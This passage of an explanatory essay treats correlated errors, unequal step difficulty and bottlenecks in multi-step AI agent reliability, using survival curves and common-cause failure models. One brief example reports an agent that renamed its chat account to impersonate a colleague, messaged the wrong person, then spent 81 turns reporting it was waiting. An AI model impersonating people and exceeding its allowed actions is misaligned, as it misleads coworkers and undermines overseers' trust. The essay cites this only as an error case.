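# When the steps of a task are not independent: correlated errors, unequal difficulty and bottlenecks in multi-step AI reliability

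## Independent steps and what departs from them

The reliability of an AI system on long tasks is the probability that it correctly completes a task with many steps. This became a practical concern when developers began to use large language models as agents, which plan, call external tools such as a search engine or a code runner, read the results and choose what to do next. An agent can be very good at each step and still fail most long tasks, because a long task offers more chances to go wrong. How quickly success falls with length depends on how errors at different steps are related. In the simplest model, errors are independent and the probability of success falls exponentially with length. Real tasks depart from this model in several ways, which matter when using results on hour-long tasks to predict how a system will do on week-long ones.

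### Tasks, runs and steps

A task is a piece of work with a definite test of success. A run is one attempt by one system at one task. Runs of the same system on the same task can end differently because language models usually pick their output partly at random.

A step is one unit of the task that can succeed or fail, but people use the word for different units. It can be a token (the word or word fragment a model produces at a time), a tool call, a subtask such as "find the bug", or a minute of human work, meaning a stretch of the task that would take a skilled person a minute. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a calculation into three steps, in which the model derives a formula, substitutes the given values and computes the answer. The same text would have far more steps if each token counted as one.

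In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single count defines a long task. In one run they describe, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two changes outside itself, and those two caused the damage. They also distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run. An agent that keeps failing and retrying can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty, so a long log sometimes reflects errors rather than a demanding task.

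### The independent-step formula

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, regardless of how earlier steps went, and the task succeeds only if every step does. A two-step task then succeeds with probability p × p, and an n-step task with probability pⁿ, which is called the independent-step formula.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p = 0.99, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37%. The success rate drops below one half at 69 steps. In general, it reaches one half near 0.69 / (1 − p) steps, so a system with a tenth of the error rate per step can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate. At p = 0.999, the halfway point is 693 steps.

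The choice of unit doesn't affect the forecast as long as the formula holds, but it does when the formula fails. Under the formula, a system that gets 99% of one-minute steps right gets 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, of one-hour steps right, and using either rate gives the same predicted success on a day's work.

Engineers know the rule as Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser. *System Reliability Theory* (Rausand and Høyland, 2004) credits him with deriving it during the Second World War, when he was brought in as a consultant after the first ten V-1 missiles had failed despite high-quality parts. Lusser's contribution was to apply the much older multiplication rule for independent events to a machine with many components.

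By 1952 this arithmetic was in use in American missile work. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 components, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and that one with 300 such components works 5% of the time. His components were "in series", meaning that the missile fails if any one of them fails. He also calculated that for a 50-component missile to abort on only 5% of flights, each component has to be 99.9% reliable.

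### Three assumptions

Rausand and Høyland add that the law is valid only "under special assumptions". *Failure of Complex Equipment*, a 1953 paper in the journal *Operations Research*, opens by stating two of them, that equipment fails if and only if one of its parts fails, and that each part fails independently of the others. The formula pⁿ also assumes that all the steps are equally reliable. Any one of these three assumptions can be false while the other two are true.

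The independent-step model assumes that every step is necessary, so that a single failure ruins the run and no later step can repair it. A missile in flight comes close to meeting this assumption, but an agent often doesn't, since it can notice that a search returned nothing and search again. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, treat the assumption as a convention and warn that agents that retry a failed tool call or revise a plan do not satisfy it. The assumption can be made true by definition if a step counts as a success exactly when the run can still succeed from there. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps do. But nobody watching the run can tell whether a good continuation still exists, so they can't tell whether a step has succeeded in this sense.

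The formula pⁿ also assumes that every step has the same success probability. If the probabilities differ, multiplying them together still gives the task's success rate, but using their average for p overstates it. For example, if nine steps never fail and one fails half the time, the average is 0.95. The formula then gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, but the task succeeds only 50% of the time.

Two steps are independent if knowing the outcome of one doesn't change the probability that the other succeeds. *Product Rule*, from the software company PTC, gives the example of two equally strong parts in the same shipment, where a shock hard enough to break one will probably break the other. If each part has reliability R and they always fail together, a system that needs both has reliability R, which is higher than the R² given by the product rule. A system that needs only one of them also has reliability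 R, which is lower than it would be if the parts failed independently. Carhart calculated that two guidance units, each 75% reliable, would give 94% reliability if either could take over from the other. If the same cause always disables both, reliability stays at 75%.

### The chain rule, which needs no independence

However the steps of a task depend on one another, the probability that all of them succeed is exactly the probability that step 1 succeeds, times the probability that step 2 succeeds *given that step 1 did*, times the probability that step 3 succeeds given that steps 1 and 2 did, and so on to step n. The independent-step formula is the special case in which all these probabilities equal p.

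Lin and colleagues show the difference with a two-step task in which one fair coin flip decides both steps. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time and so does the task, but multiplying the two chances gives 1/4. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 1/4, but the task can never succeed. The chain rule gives the right answer in both cases because its second factor, the chance that the second step succeeds given that the first did, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

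Correlation, a number between −1 and 1, is the usual measure of this kind of dependence. It is positive if two steps tend to succeed or fail together, negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails, and zero for independent steps. With two steps, the correlation and the two separate success probabilities are enough to calculate the exact probability that both succeed. With more steps, as Lin and colleagues note, correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the probability that all the steps succeed.

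The chain rule also shows that p in the formula should be the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first error, after which every step fails. Its steps are heavily dependent, yet it completes ten steps with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, just as the independent-step formula gives. Now suppose an evaluator instead measures each step's marginal success, which is averaged over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong. These marginals fall from 0.99 at the first step to 0.90 at the tenth, and their product is only 58% because it counts a single error many times. An exponential fall in success therefore does not prove that steps are independent, since constant conditional probabilities are enough to produce it. Liu and colleagues rely on the same fact to derive a guarantee for chains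 of checked steps. If each step has at least some fixed probability of being correct whenever all earlier steps were correct, then the probability that all n steps are correct is at least the n-th power of that fixed probability, even if the steps are dependent.

Lin and colleagues measured the size of this gap in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores that provides an exact label for each step. In both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier ones had, and multiplying each step's overall success rate underestimated the chance of completing a run without an error at every length beyond a few steps. In chained question-answering, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and there the interval barely excluded zero. Results from two models in one simulated environment give little support for any general figure, and they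 found no other direct measurements in the literature they surveyed.

### Failure rate, survival curve and time horizon

The failure rate, or hazard, is the probability of failing at the next step given that every earlier step succeeded. It is one minus the corresponding factor in the chain rule. If the failure rate is constant, a run that has completed 200 steps is as likely to fail at its next step as one that has just begun. If the rate falls as the run goes on, the longer run is less likely to fail at its next step, and if the rate rises, it is more likely to.

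A survival curve plots the share of runs that have not yet failed after each step. It contains the same information as the failure rate at each step, accumulated over the run. Its far end is hard to measure because only the runs that survive to late steps provide data about them. If 1,000 runs each have a 1% chance of failing at every step, only about 49 remain after 300 steps.

Evaluators of AI agents more often plot a similar-looking curve, the share of tasks a system completes against the length of the task. A survival curve follows runs through one task, whereas this success curve compares tasks of different lengths. The two agree only if a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer.

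The time horizon is the task length at which a system's success curve falls to a stated probability, usually 50%. Length means the time a skilled human would need, not the time the machine takes. The philosopher Toby Ord's half-life model assumes a constant failure rate. If that rate is 1% per minute of human work, the 50% horizon is 69 minutes, the 80% horizon is 22 minutes and the 99% horizon is one minute.

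### Four departures

Steps are not independent when they share a cause of failure, even if no step influences another. A cook who mistakes a Celsius oven setting for Fahrenheit ruins the bread, the cake and the biscuits with one error. Similarly, an agent that misreads an instruction can fail at several steps.

With carry-over, one step does influence the next, as when a carpenter cuts the first shelf too short and then uses it as the template for the rest. Wang and colleagues describe an example in a run of 98 actions. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

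Bottleneck steps are so much harder than the rest that they largely determine whether the task succeeds. Planning a trip may involve thirty bookings that anyone can make and one visa application that often fails. Adding ten more hotel reservations barely changes the chance of success. The steps may still be independent, but the assumption that they are equally difficult is wrong.

Unequal difficulty between tasks is easy to confuse with irregularities inside a task. For example, an hour's drive on an empty motorway and an hour's drive over a snowy mountain pass may each follow the independent-step formula exactly, but with a different p. A researcher who pools them and fits a single p gets a curve that describes neither drive.

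### Flatter and sharper, on two different axes

These departures change the shape of success curves, which people then call "flatter" or "sharper". The meaning of these words depends on the variable on the horizontal axis.

The independent-step formula gives a reference curve for success rate against task length. Under this formula, a system with a 69-minute horizon, meaning it completes half of tasks that long, completes 71% of tasks half that long and 25% of tasks twice that long. A flatter curve through the same 50% point might give 61% and 38%, which is worse than the reference on short tasks and better on long ones. A sharper curve might give 84% and 6%. Pooling easy and hard tasks tends to flatten the curve, because hard tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths, while the system still completes easy tasks at lengths where it would fail the average task.

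Against model scale, the task stays fixed and the model grows, in the number of its parameters or the amount of computation spent on training it. A sharper curve here is one that climbs from near zero to near one over a narrower range of model sizes. Independent steps produce sharpness of this kind all by themselves, as the arithmetic for a steadily improving model shows:

| Success per step | 10 independent steps | 100 independent steps | 100 steps that all succeed or fail together |
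|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 95% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

When all steps share one cause of failure, as in the last column, the sharpness disappears. The curve against length also becomes flat, because a hundred steps are then no riskier than one.

A bottleneck can make the success curve nearly flat against task length but steep against model scale. If a task has one hard step that the current model gets right half the time, and its other steps almost never fail, the model will complete both a ten-step version and a hundred-step version about half the time. If the next smaller model gets the hard step right 10% of the time and the next larger one 90%, success on the whole task rises from about 10% to 50% to 90% across the three model sizes.

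## The case for a constant failure rate

Two people have argued that something close to the independent-step formula describes real AI systems. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied it to tokens and concluded that long outputs from language models are bound to go wrong. Toby Ord's argument is less well known but much harder to dismiss. He applied the formula to minutes of human work and found that it roughly matched measured success rates.

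### LeCun's argument from tokens

Today's language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun (2023) based an argument on this in a lecture slide, and PPC Land reported that he was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025 (*LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*).

In his 2024 Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun pictures all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has probability e of taking the text out of the smaller tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, the chance of a correct answer halves every 69 tokens, or roughly every fifty words. LeCun concludes that this cannot be fixed "without a major redesign".

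LeCun acknowledges that independence is a weak point, calling it "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). But his conclusion doesn't need it. By the chain rule, if the probability of leaving the correct tree is at least some fixed amount h at every token, given that the text is still inside it, then the probability of a correct answer is at most (1 − h)ⁿ, however the tokens depend on one another. This is the mirror image of the guarantee that Liu and colleagues derived for chains of checked steps. The dispute is therefore about whether the failure rate has a positive minimum, as LeCun's argument requires.

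Fridman asked LeCun whether a model might be drawn toward the truth, since the truth is presumably well represented in the training data. LeCun said no, because developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, but these are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and the model can fail badly on the rest. He gave the example of an English question that a model answers well until someone replaces a few of its words with their equivalents in another language.

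A 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, includes a more mathematical defence. If a model's probabilities for the next token differ slightly from those of the human text it imitates, a long passage by the model is much less probable as human text than a typical human passage of the same length, and the gap grows exponentially with length. As the model writes more, its text looks less like its training data, and it has no examples of how to continue correctly from there.

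Another participant replied that the improbability of an exact sequence doesn't matter, because a model only needs to continue sensibly from where it is, not reproduce the passage a human would have written. The defender then softened his view and suggested that different abilities break down at different lengths. Grammar might never break down, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text. Scientific papers should be harder, because scientists do most of their thinking out of public view. If he is right, a model's failure rate depends on whether its training text shows people recovering from mistakes, so the lowest rate it can reach may differ between tasks.

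### Wrong tokens and fatal tokens

The formula's meaning depends on what e measures. If e is the ordinary rate of wrong tokens, one could measure it, but wrong tokens are often harmless. A participant in the LessWrong discussion, identified as Gwern in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can state a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. Its probability of error rises and then falls, which can't happen if errors only accumulate. If 1% of tokens were wrong, the formula would give a model that reasons for 5,000 tokens essentially no chance of ending with the right answer.

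Now suppose e is the probability of writing a token after which the model can no longer reach a correct answer. Errors are then fatal by definition, as they are when a step counts as a success if the run can still succeed afterward. But e could be thousands of times smaller than the rate of wrong tokens. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, its average fatal error rate is about seven per million tokens. LeCun's argument gives no way to estimate this rate in advance and no reason to expect it to be the same at every token.

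Arbuzov and colleagues give one reason why the error rate would not be constant across tokens. They cite measurements suggesting that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on text far back in the document, such as factual claims, logical connectives and references to things named earlier. The rest follow from grammar and the nearby words, and the paper treats their error rate as close to zero once there is enough context. If 9% of tokens each have a 1% chance of error and the others have none, a 1,000-token answer is right 40% of the time. With a 1% error rate on every token, it would be right 0.004% of the time.

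The decay is much slower, but it is still exponential. If the share of key tokens stays at 9%, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 770 tokens instead of every 69. The decay stops being exponential only if that share shrinks as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, reasoning that even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

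Miranda (2026) argues in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is valid under the three assumptions of the independent-step formula. Whether real systems meet those assumptions is an empirical question, especially when a model works with a verifier, a program that checks each step and lets the model back up and try again. Miranda proposes fitting two curves to the success rates of such systems at different lengths. One is LeCun's, and the other comes from a model in which a run can leave the correct path and return to it. If the second fits better, LeCun's argument is false as a model of the systems people run.

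Miranda reports no results, but I think the distinction is correct.

A system that catches its errors can succeed even with a high rate of wrong tokens. One such system, which voted on every move, completed a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake.

### Ord's half-life

Ord avoids the problem of defining a fatal token by working backwards from finished tasks. If an agent makes a mistake and fixes it, the run still counts as a success, so the measured failure rate already accounts for corrected mistakes.

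*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and measured each task's length by how long it took people. It then fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's success rates, with task length on a logarithmic scale. The curve has two parameters, which set its position and steepness.

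Ord fitted an exponential curve to the same success rates for six agents. The curve has one parameter, the half-life, which is the agent's 50% horizon. It fitted better for some agents and worse for others, and Ord judged it about as good overall. He argued that it was also more plausible before seeing the data, since it is the simplest survival curve. He judged the fits from charts, though, and called for a formal statistical comparison.

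Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour, so each extra hour halves its chance of success. It succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks, about 6% of four-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. The middle column below shows the longest task it can handle at a required success rate s, which is 60 × ln(s) / ln(0.5) minutes. The last column shows Ord's estimates of how long the horizon at each success rate takes to reach the 50% horizon's current length, assuming that horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated at the time.

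| Required success rate | Longest task with a one-hour half-life | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | none |
| 80% | 19 minutes | about 1 year |
| 90% | 9 minutes | about 2 years |
| 99% | 52 seconds | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | about 6 years |

If horizons doubled every four months instead, the delay for 99% would be about two years.

Since the half-life is the only parameter, the ratio between any two horizons is the same for every agent, and the 80% horizon should always be 0.322 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR measured 15. Ord considered this within the margin of error, which is fair for a single noisy estimate, but a lower 80% horizon is also what one would expect if the failure rate fell as tasks got longer.

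METR also found that the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. A constant failure rate that halves every seven months would explain this, but so would any curve that keeps its shape and stretches to longer tasks. Dividing the failure rate by some factor at every point multiplies all the horizons by that factor only if the rate is constant, although Ord says in the copy of the paper on his website that it always does. If the rate falls during a task, halving it everywhere more than doubles each horizon.

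### From the curve to the mechanism

Ord reads the exponential as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in a row, and that an agent fails the task if it fails any subtask. A longer task simply contains more subtasks. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

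The subtasks don't have to be equally long. In Ord's model, the total human time determines the chance of success, no matter how one divides up the task.

The success curve alone gives little support for Ord's further suggestion that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Suppose one agent makes a mistake in 1% of minutes and never repairs any, while another makes a mistake in 5% of minutes and promptly repairs four out of five. Both have a fatal failure rate of 1% per minute, so they have the same success curve, although the second is much better at recovering. Telling them apart requires examining what happened during the runs.

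### Why a constant rate is a sensible default

A constant failure rate suits the role of null hypothesis, the assumption a researcher keeps until the data give a reason to drop it, because any model in which the rate changes over a task needs at least one more parameter. Ord claimed in 2025 that METR's data did not yet justify adding one. An exponential fit is useful even when it is wrong, because the direction in which it misses the data shows whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they go on.

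A constant rate also means that an agent's chance of failing next does not depend on its progress so far. Ord points out that this would be surprising in a reasoning agent. One might expect the agent to benefit from what it has learned about the task, or to suffer from accumulating notes and half-finished work. The rate can be constant only if such effects are small or cancel out.

A constant failure rate doesn't require all steps to be equally hard. Suppose that tasks are made of one-minute steps drawn at random from a single pool, in which nine steps in ten never fail and the rest fail 10% of the time. The average failure rate over the pool is 1%, although no individual step has that rate. The average success rate on n-minute tasks is then exactly 0.99ⁿ, which is about 55% for hour-long tasks.

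Individual hour-long tasks vary around this figure. A task with three hard steps succeeds 73% of the time, one with six 53%, and one with ten 35%. If every task had exactly six hard steps, the average would be 53%, slightly below what the formula gives. Tasks with few hard steps raise the average to the formula's value. So the exponential can accurately describe a collection of tasks even if it doesn't describe any single task in it.

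This works only if all the tasks draw their steps from the same pool and drawing one hard step doesn't make the next more likely to be hard. If some tasks draw from a much harder pool than others, the combined curve for all the tasks is flatter than an exponential.

### The limits Ord set on his claim

Ord raised this last problem himself. Some of METR's tasks are probably easier per minute of human work than others, and pooling them could make the failure rate seem to fall as tasks get longer, even if it were constant within every task.

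METR's results for people raise a similar difficulty. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on 25% at three hours, 12.5% at six and about 6% at twelve, but they succeeded on more than 20% of the longest tasks. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting mistakes. He also noted that the data combined people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant failure rate. This doesn't affect the agents' curves, because METR fitted each agent separately.

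He was also cautious about generalising from METR's tasks, because they could all be scored automatically, didn't require agents to deal with other agents, and had loose limits on resources. The time a task takes a person also doesn't always track its difficulty for an AI system. People can solve some spatial puzzles in seconds that AI systems can't solve at all, while an AI system can quickly finish rote mathematics that would take a person a very long time.

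Ord claimed only that the failure rate seemed roughly constant in METR's data. He dropped that claim in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Weibull fits, which allow the failure rate to rise or fall, showed it falling for every model.

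## Shared causes that make steps fail together

A shared cause can make the failure rate fall during a run. An agent that misreads its instructions will probably go wrong in the first few steps. The runs that get past those steps are mostly ones in which the agent read the instructions correctly, so they are less likely to fail later.

Reliability engineers have modelled shared causes of failure since the 1970s, mainly because one cause can disable a component and its backup at the same time. A task that needs every step has no backups, and shared causes raise its chance of success if each step's own success rate stays the same. In the same way, a machine with two necessary parts fails less often if the parts always break together than if they break independently.

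### What counts as a common cause

Rausand and Lundteigen write in their engineering lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that there is no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure after almost fifty years of analysis. The definition they find most comprehensive, from Smith and Watson in 1980, requires several items to fail within a critical period, such as one flight, because of a single underlying defect or physical phenomenon. It excludes cascades, in which one failure causes the next.

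For AI agents, that exclusion separates common causes from carry-over. Suppose an agent reads the date 03/04 as 4 March when the user meant 3 April, and books both the flight and the hotel for the wrong day. The misreading is a common cause, because correcting the flight would leave the hotel wrong. If the agent instead mistypes the flight date and then copies the hotel date from the flight confirmation, the hotel error is carry-over, because correcting the flight before the date is copied would also prevent it.

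Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the common property that exposes several items to the root cause, such as shared software, staff or location. In an agent's run, the root cause might be a gap in the model's training, and the coupling factor would be that the same model carries out every step.

### Two steps

Suppose two steps have marginal success probabilities p₁ and p₂. The difference between the true probability that both succeed and the independent product p₁p₂ is the covariance of the two outcomes. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of each outcome, which is √(p(1 − p)) for anything that either succeeds or fails, gives the correlation ρ. Rearranging:

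P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example from Lin and colleagues, the formula becomes 1/4 + ρ/4, where ρ is 1 if both steps succeed on heads and −1 if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

With two steps at 90% each, the formula gives a joint success rate of 0.81 + 0.09ρ. This ranges from 80%, when the steps never fail in the same run (ρ ≈ −0.11), to 90%, when they always fail together. Lin and colleagues state that, in general, joint success can't exceed the success rate of the less reliable step or fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1. For reliable steps, dependence can therefore raise joint success above the independent estimate by much more than it can lower it.

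### One shock for the whole run

The engineer Karl Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits a component's failure rate into an independent part and a part caused by a shared shock that disables every component at once. β is the shared fraction or, equivalently, the probability that a given failure of a component comes from the shared shock.

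In a ten-step task where each step fails 10% of the time and β = 0.5, a shock such as a misread goal ruins all ten steps in 5% of runs. In the other 95%, each step must fail independently 5.3% of the time to bring its total failure rate to 10%, since 0.95 × 0.947 is 0.90. The task then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.947¹⁰, or 55%, compared with 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, if the steps were fully independent.

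In both cases, about 1,000 of the 10,000 steps fail over 1,000 runs. If the steps fail independently, the failures are spread across about 650 runs. With the shared shock, 50 runs contain 500 of the failures, and only about 450 runs fail in total.

The chain rule gives the same 55%. The first step succeeds 90% of the time, but a run that gets past it can't have suffered the shock, so every later step succeeds 94.7% of the time.

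| Share of each step's failures due to the shared shock (β) | 2 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 82% | 38% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 85% | 55% | 6% |
| 90% | 89% | 81% | 52% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Unless the shock accounts for every failure, success still falls exponentially with length, at a rate that depends on the independent failures.

Engineers usually guard against common causes with diversity, for example by buying two sensors from different manufacturers. The table implies that diversity helps a chain of necessary steps only if it makes the steps themselves more reliable. If ten different models with nothing in common each do one of ten necessary steps with 90% reliability, the whole task succeeds 35% of the time. If one model does all ten steps with the same step reliability and β = 0.5, the task succeeds 55% of the time.

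Engineers often estimate β with checklists. The checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions and gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of equipment. A 1987 checklist by Humphreys allows values from 0.1% to 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in IEC 61508 look arbitrary and come with no explanation. These values describe separate pieces of hardware. The steps of one AI run share a model, a prompt and a growing record of earlier work, so I expect β to be higher for them.

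*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the beta-factor model to several language models that answer the same request. It varies the shared fraction from 0 to 1 and leaves estimating it to future work. The shared fraction is a fraction of the most reliable model's failures, because a cause that makes every model fail can't occur more often than the best model fails. The same limit applies to steps. If one step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a shock that makes every step fail can happen in at most 0.1% of runs. Most long tasks include some steps this easy, so a single shock that hits every step rarely describes such tasks well.

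### Shocks that hit some of the steps

The statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published a more flexible model in 1967. Any group of components can have its own shock, the shocks arrive independently, and a component fails as soon as a shock hits any group it belongs to.

In an agent's run, a misread goal can affect every step, while a bad plan affects only the steps that follow it. A missing skill, such as reading charts, spoils only the steps that need it. A broken search tool affects the steps that call it.

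Suppose a task has ten steps, four of which use a search tool. The agent misreads the goal in 3% of runs, which makes every step fail, and the tool is down in 4% of runs, which makes the four searches fail. Each step also has a 2% chance of failing on its own. The run succeeds only if none of these failures happens, so its probability of success is 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 76%.

An evaluator who measured the steps separately would find 95.1% success on the six ordinary steps and 91.3% on the four searches. Multiplying all ten rates gives 51%. The product is too low because it counts the misread goal ten times and the tool outage four times, though each can ruin a run only once.

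To use such a model, an analyst has to decide which components to group together. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, follows an older guide that groups components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The NRC warns that uncertainty in this kind of analysis can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. Such an overestimate makes a reactor with backup pumps look less safe than it is, but it makes a task look more likely to succeed if the task is a chain of necessary steps with known success rates.

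Real shocks also don't always disable every component they reach. In the binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, each component exposed to a shock fails with some fixed probability, independently of the others. In Rausand and Lundteigen's example of a three-channel system with a 20% failure probability, a shock disables at least two channels 10.4% of the time and all three only 0.8% of the time.

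A vaguely worded request might affect an agent this way. Suppose 25% of runs start with a misunderstanding that makes each step fail with probability 20%. As in the beta-factor example, shared failures make up 5 percentage points of each step's 10% failure rate, and the rest are independent. But ten-step success is 45% instead of 55%, because the shared cause is weaker but affects more runs.

This model is hard to fit to data. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that an engineer has to record every shock, including those that caused no failure. An evaluator of agents would likewise have to notice misunderstandings that did no harm.

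### Good runs and bad runs

The beta-binomial model replaces the shock with a condition that varies in severity. Each run has its own step success probability, which is drawn from a beta distribution at the start and then stays fixed. Beta distributions are a flexible family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1, and are unrelated to the β of the beta-factor model. Within a run, the steps are independent. An agent that understood the task perfectly might get 99.9% of its steps right, one that half understood it 80%, and one that missed the point 10%.

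The success rate on n steps is the average of each run's step success rate raised to the power n. This is higher than the average step success rate raised to the power n, because raising to a power increases faster at higher rates, so the good runs add more than the bad runs take away. If half of all runs have a step success rate of 100% and half have 80%, the average is 90%, and ten-step success is (100% + 11%)/2, or about 55%. If every run had a step success rate of 90%, ten-step success would be about 35%.

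Tunctürk and colleagues use the same arithmetic to estimate the chance that a system handles ten future requests without a failure. They put a beta distribution on each agent's reliability and point out that plugging one estimated failure rate into the formula slightly understates the expected chance. Their distribution describes an assessor's uncertainty about a fixed rate, whereas in the multi-step version the rate itself differs between runs.

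The table below compares the models for steps that each succeed 90% of the time. I chose the beta distribution so that any two steps have the same correlation as in the beta-factor model with β = 0.5. Under this distribution, about 60% of runs have a step success rate above 99%, and about 7% have one below 50%.

| Model | Correlation between any two steps | 2 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
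| Independent steps | 0 | 81% | 35% | 0.5% |
| One shared shock (β = 0.5) | 0.47 | 85% | 55% | 6% |
| Beta-binomial | 0.47 | 85% | 73% | 61% |

With the shared shock, the failure rate drops after the first step and then stays at 5.3%. In the beta-binomial model it keeps dropping, to 5.3% at the second step and 1.1% at the tenth, because bad runs keep failing and good ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

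### Why pairs of steps are not enough

The two dependent models have the same success rate for every step and the same correlation for every pair of steps, but they differ in how often three or more steps fail together. At 50 steps, one predicts a task success rate ten times as high as the other's. Measurements of pairs alone cannot distinguish the two models.

A task can succeed less often than it would with independent steps even when every pair of steps is positively correlated. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in 40% of runs and fails all three steps of a task. In the other 60%, it has enough budget for only two steps, and each pair is equally likely to be the one it finishes. Each step then succeeds in 40% of runs. Both steps in any given pair succeed in 20% of runs, more than the 16% expected if they were independent, so all the pairwise correlations are positive. Yet the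 agent never completes all three steps, while independent steps with the same 40% success rate would all succeed in 6.4% of runs.

In 1967, Esary, Proschan and Walkup defined a stronger condition called association. Outcomes are associated if every two quantities computed from them that never decrease when a failure becomes a success have a covariance of zero or more. If steps are associated, the probability that they all succeed is at least the product of their marginal success probabilities.

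The proof uses two indicators, one equal to 1 if the first n − 1 steps all succeed and the other equal to 1 if step n succeeds, with each equal to 0 otherwise. Additional successes can never lower either indicator, so their covariance is at least zero. The probability that all n steps succeed is therefore at least the probability that the first n − 1 all succeed times the probability that step n succeeds. Repeating the argument for the earlier steps shows that this probability is at least the product of the n individual success probabilities.

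Independent causes produce associated steps whenever each cause pushes all the steps it affects in the same direction. This covers all of the shock models above and the beta-binomial. It doesn't cover a budget that one step uses up at the expense of another, or conditions that help some steps and hurt others, such as caution that makes an agent better at checking its work but worse at finishing on time.

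Lin and colleagues give a version of the condition that an evaluator can measure. For each step, they take the correlation between its success and the event that *every* earlier step succeeded. If none of these correlations is negative, the product of the steps' marginal success rates can't overstate the overall success rate. In the budget example, the third step is positively correlated with each earlier step alone, but it never succeeds when both of them have.

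They also derive how far a step's success probability in a so far flawless run exceeds its marginal p. If R is the probability that all earlier steps succeeded and r is the correlation just described, the difference is

r √(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R)/R)

The last factor grows as flawless runs become rarer. For example, if a step has a 90% marginal success rate and r = 0.1, it succeeds in 93% of the runs that are still flawless when half of all runs are, and in 99% of them when only a tenth are. A weak correlation can therefore have a large effect late in a long task.

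The result limits what shared causes can explain. Some systems estimate their chance of success by multiplying the model's reported confidence at each step. Lin and colleagues conclude that if this estimate is much too high, positive dependence between steps can't be the only reason. The reported confidences also need checking.

### The claim that positive correlation speeds up decay

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on tasks of different lengths and found that success often fell faster than the independent-step formula predicts. They attribute this to positive correlation between errors and offer a derivation in an appendix.

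It starts with T steps that each fail with probability ε. Each pair of failures has covariance ρε², where ρ is a positive number that isn't the usual correlation coefficient. Khanal and colleagues correctly calculate that the variance of the number of failed steps is Tε(1 − ε) + T(T − 1)ρε², so positive covariance makes the number of failures vary more between runs. They then conclude that

P(all succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

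which would fall faster than exponentially as T grows.

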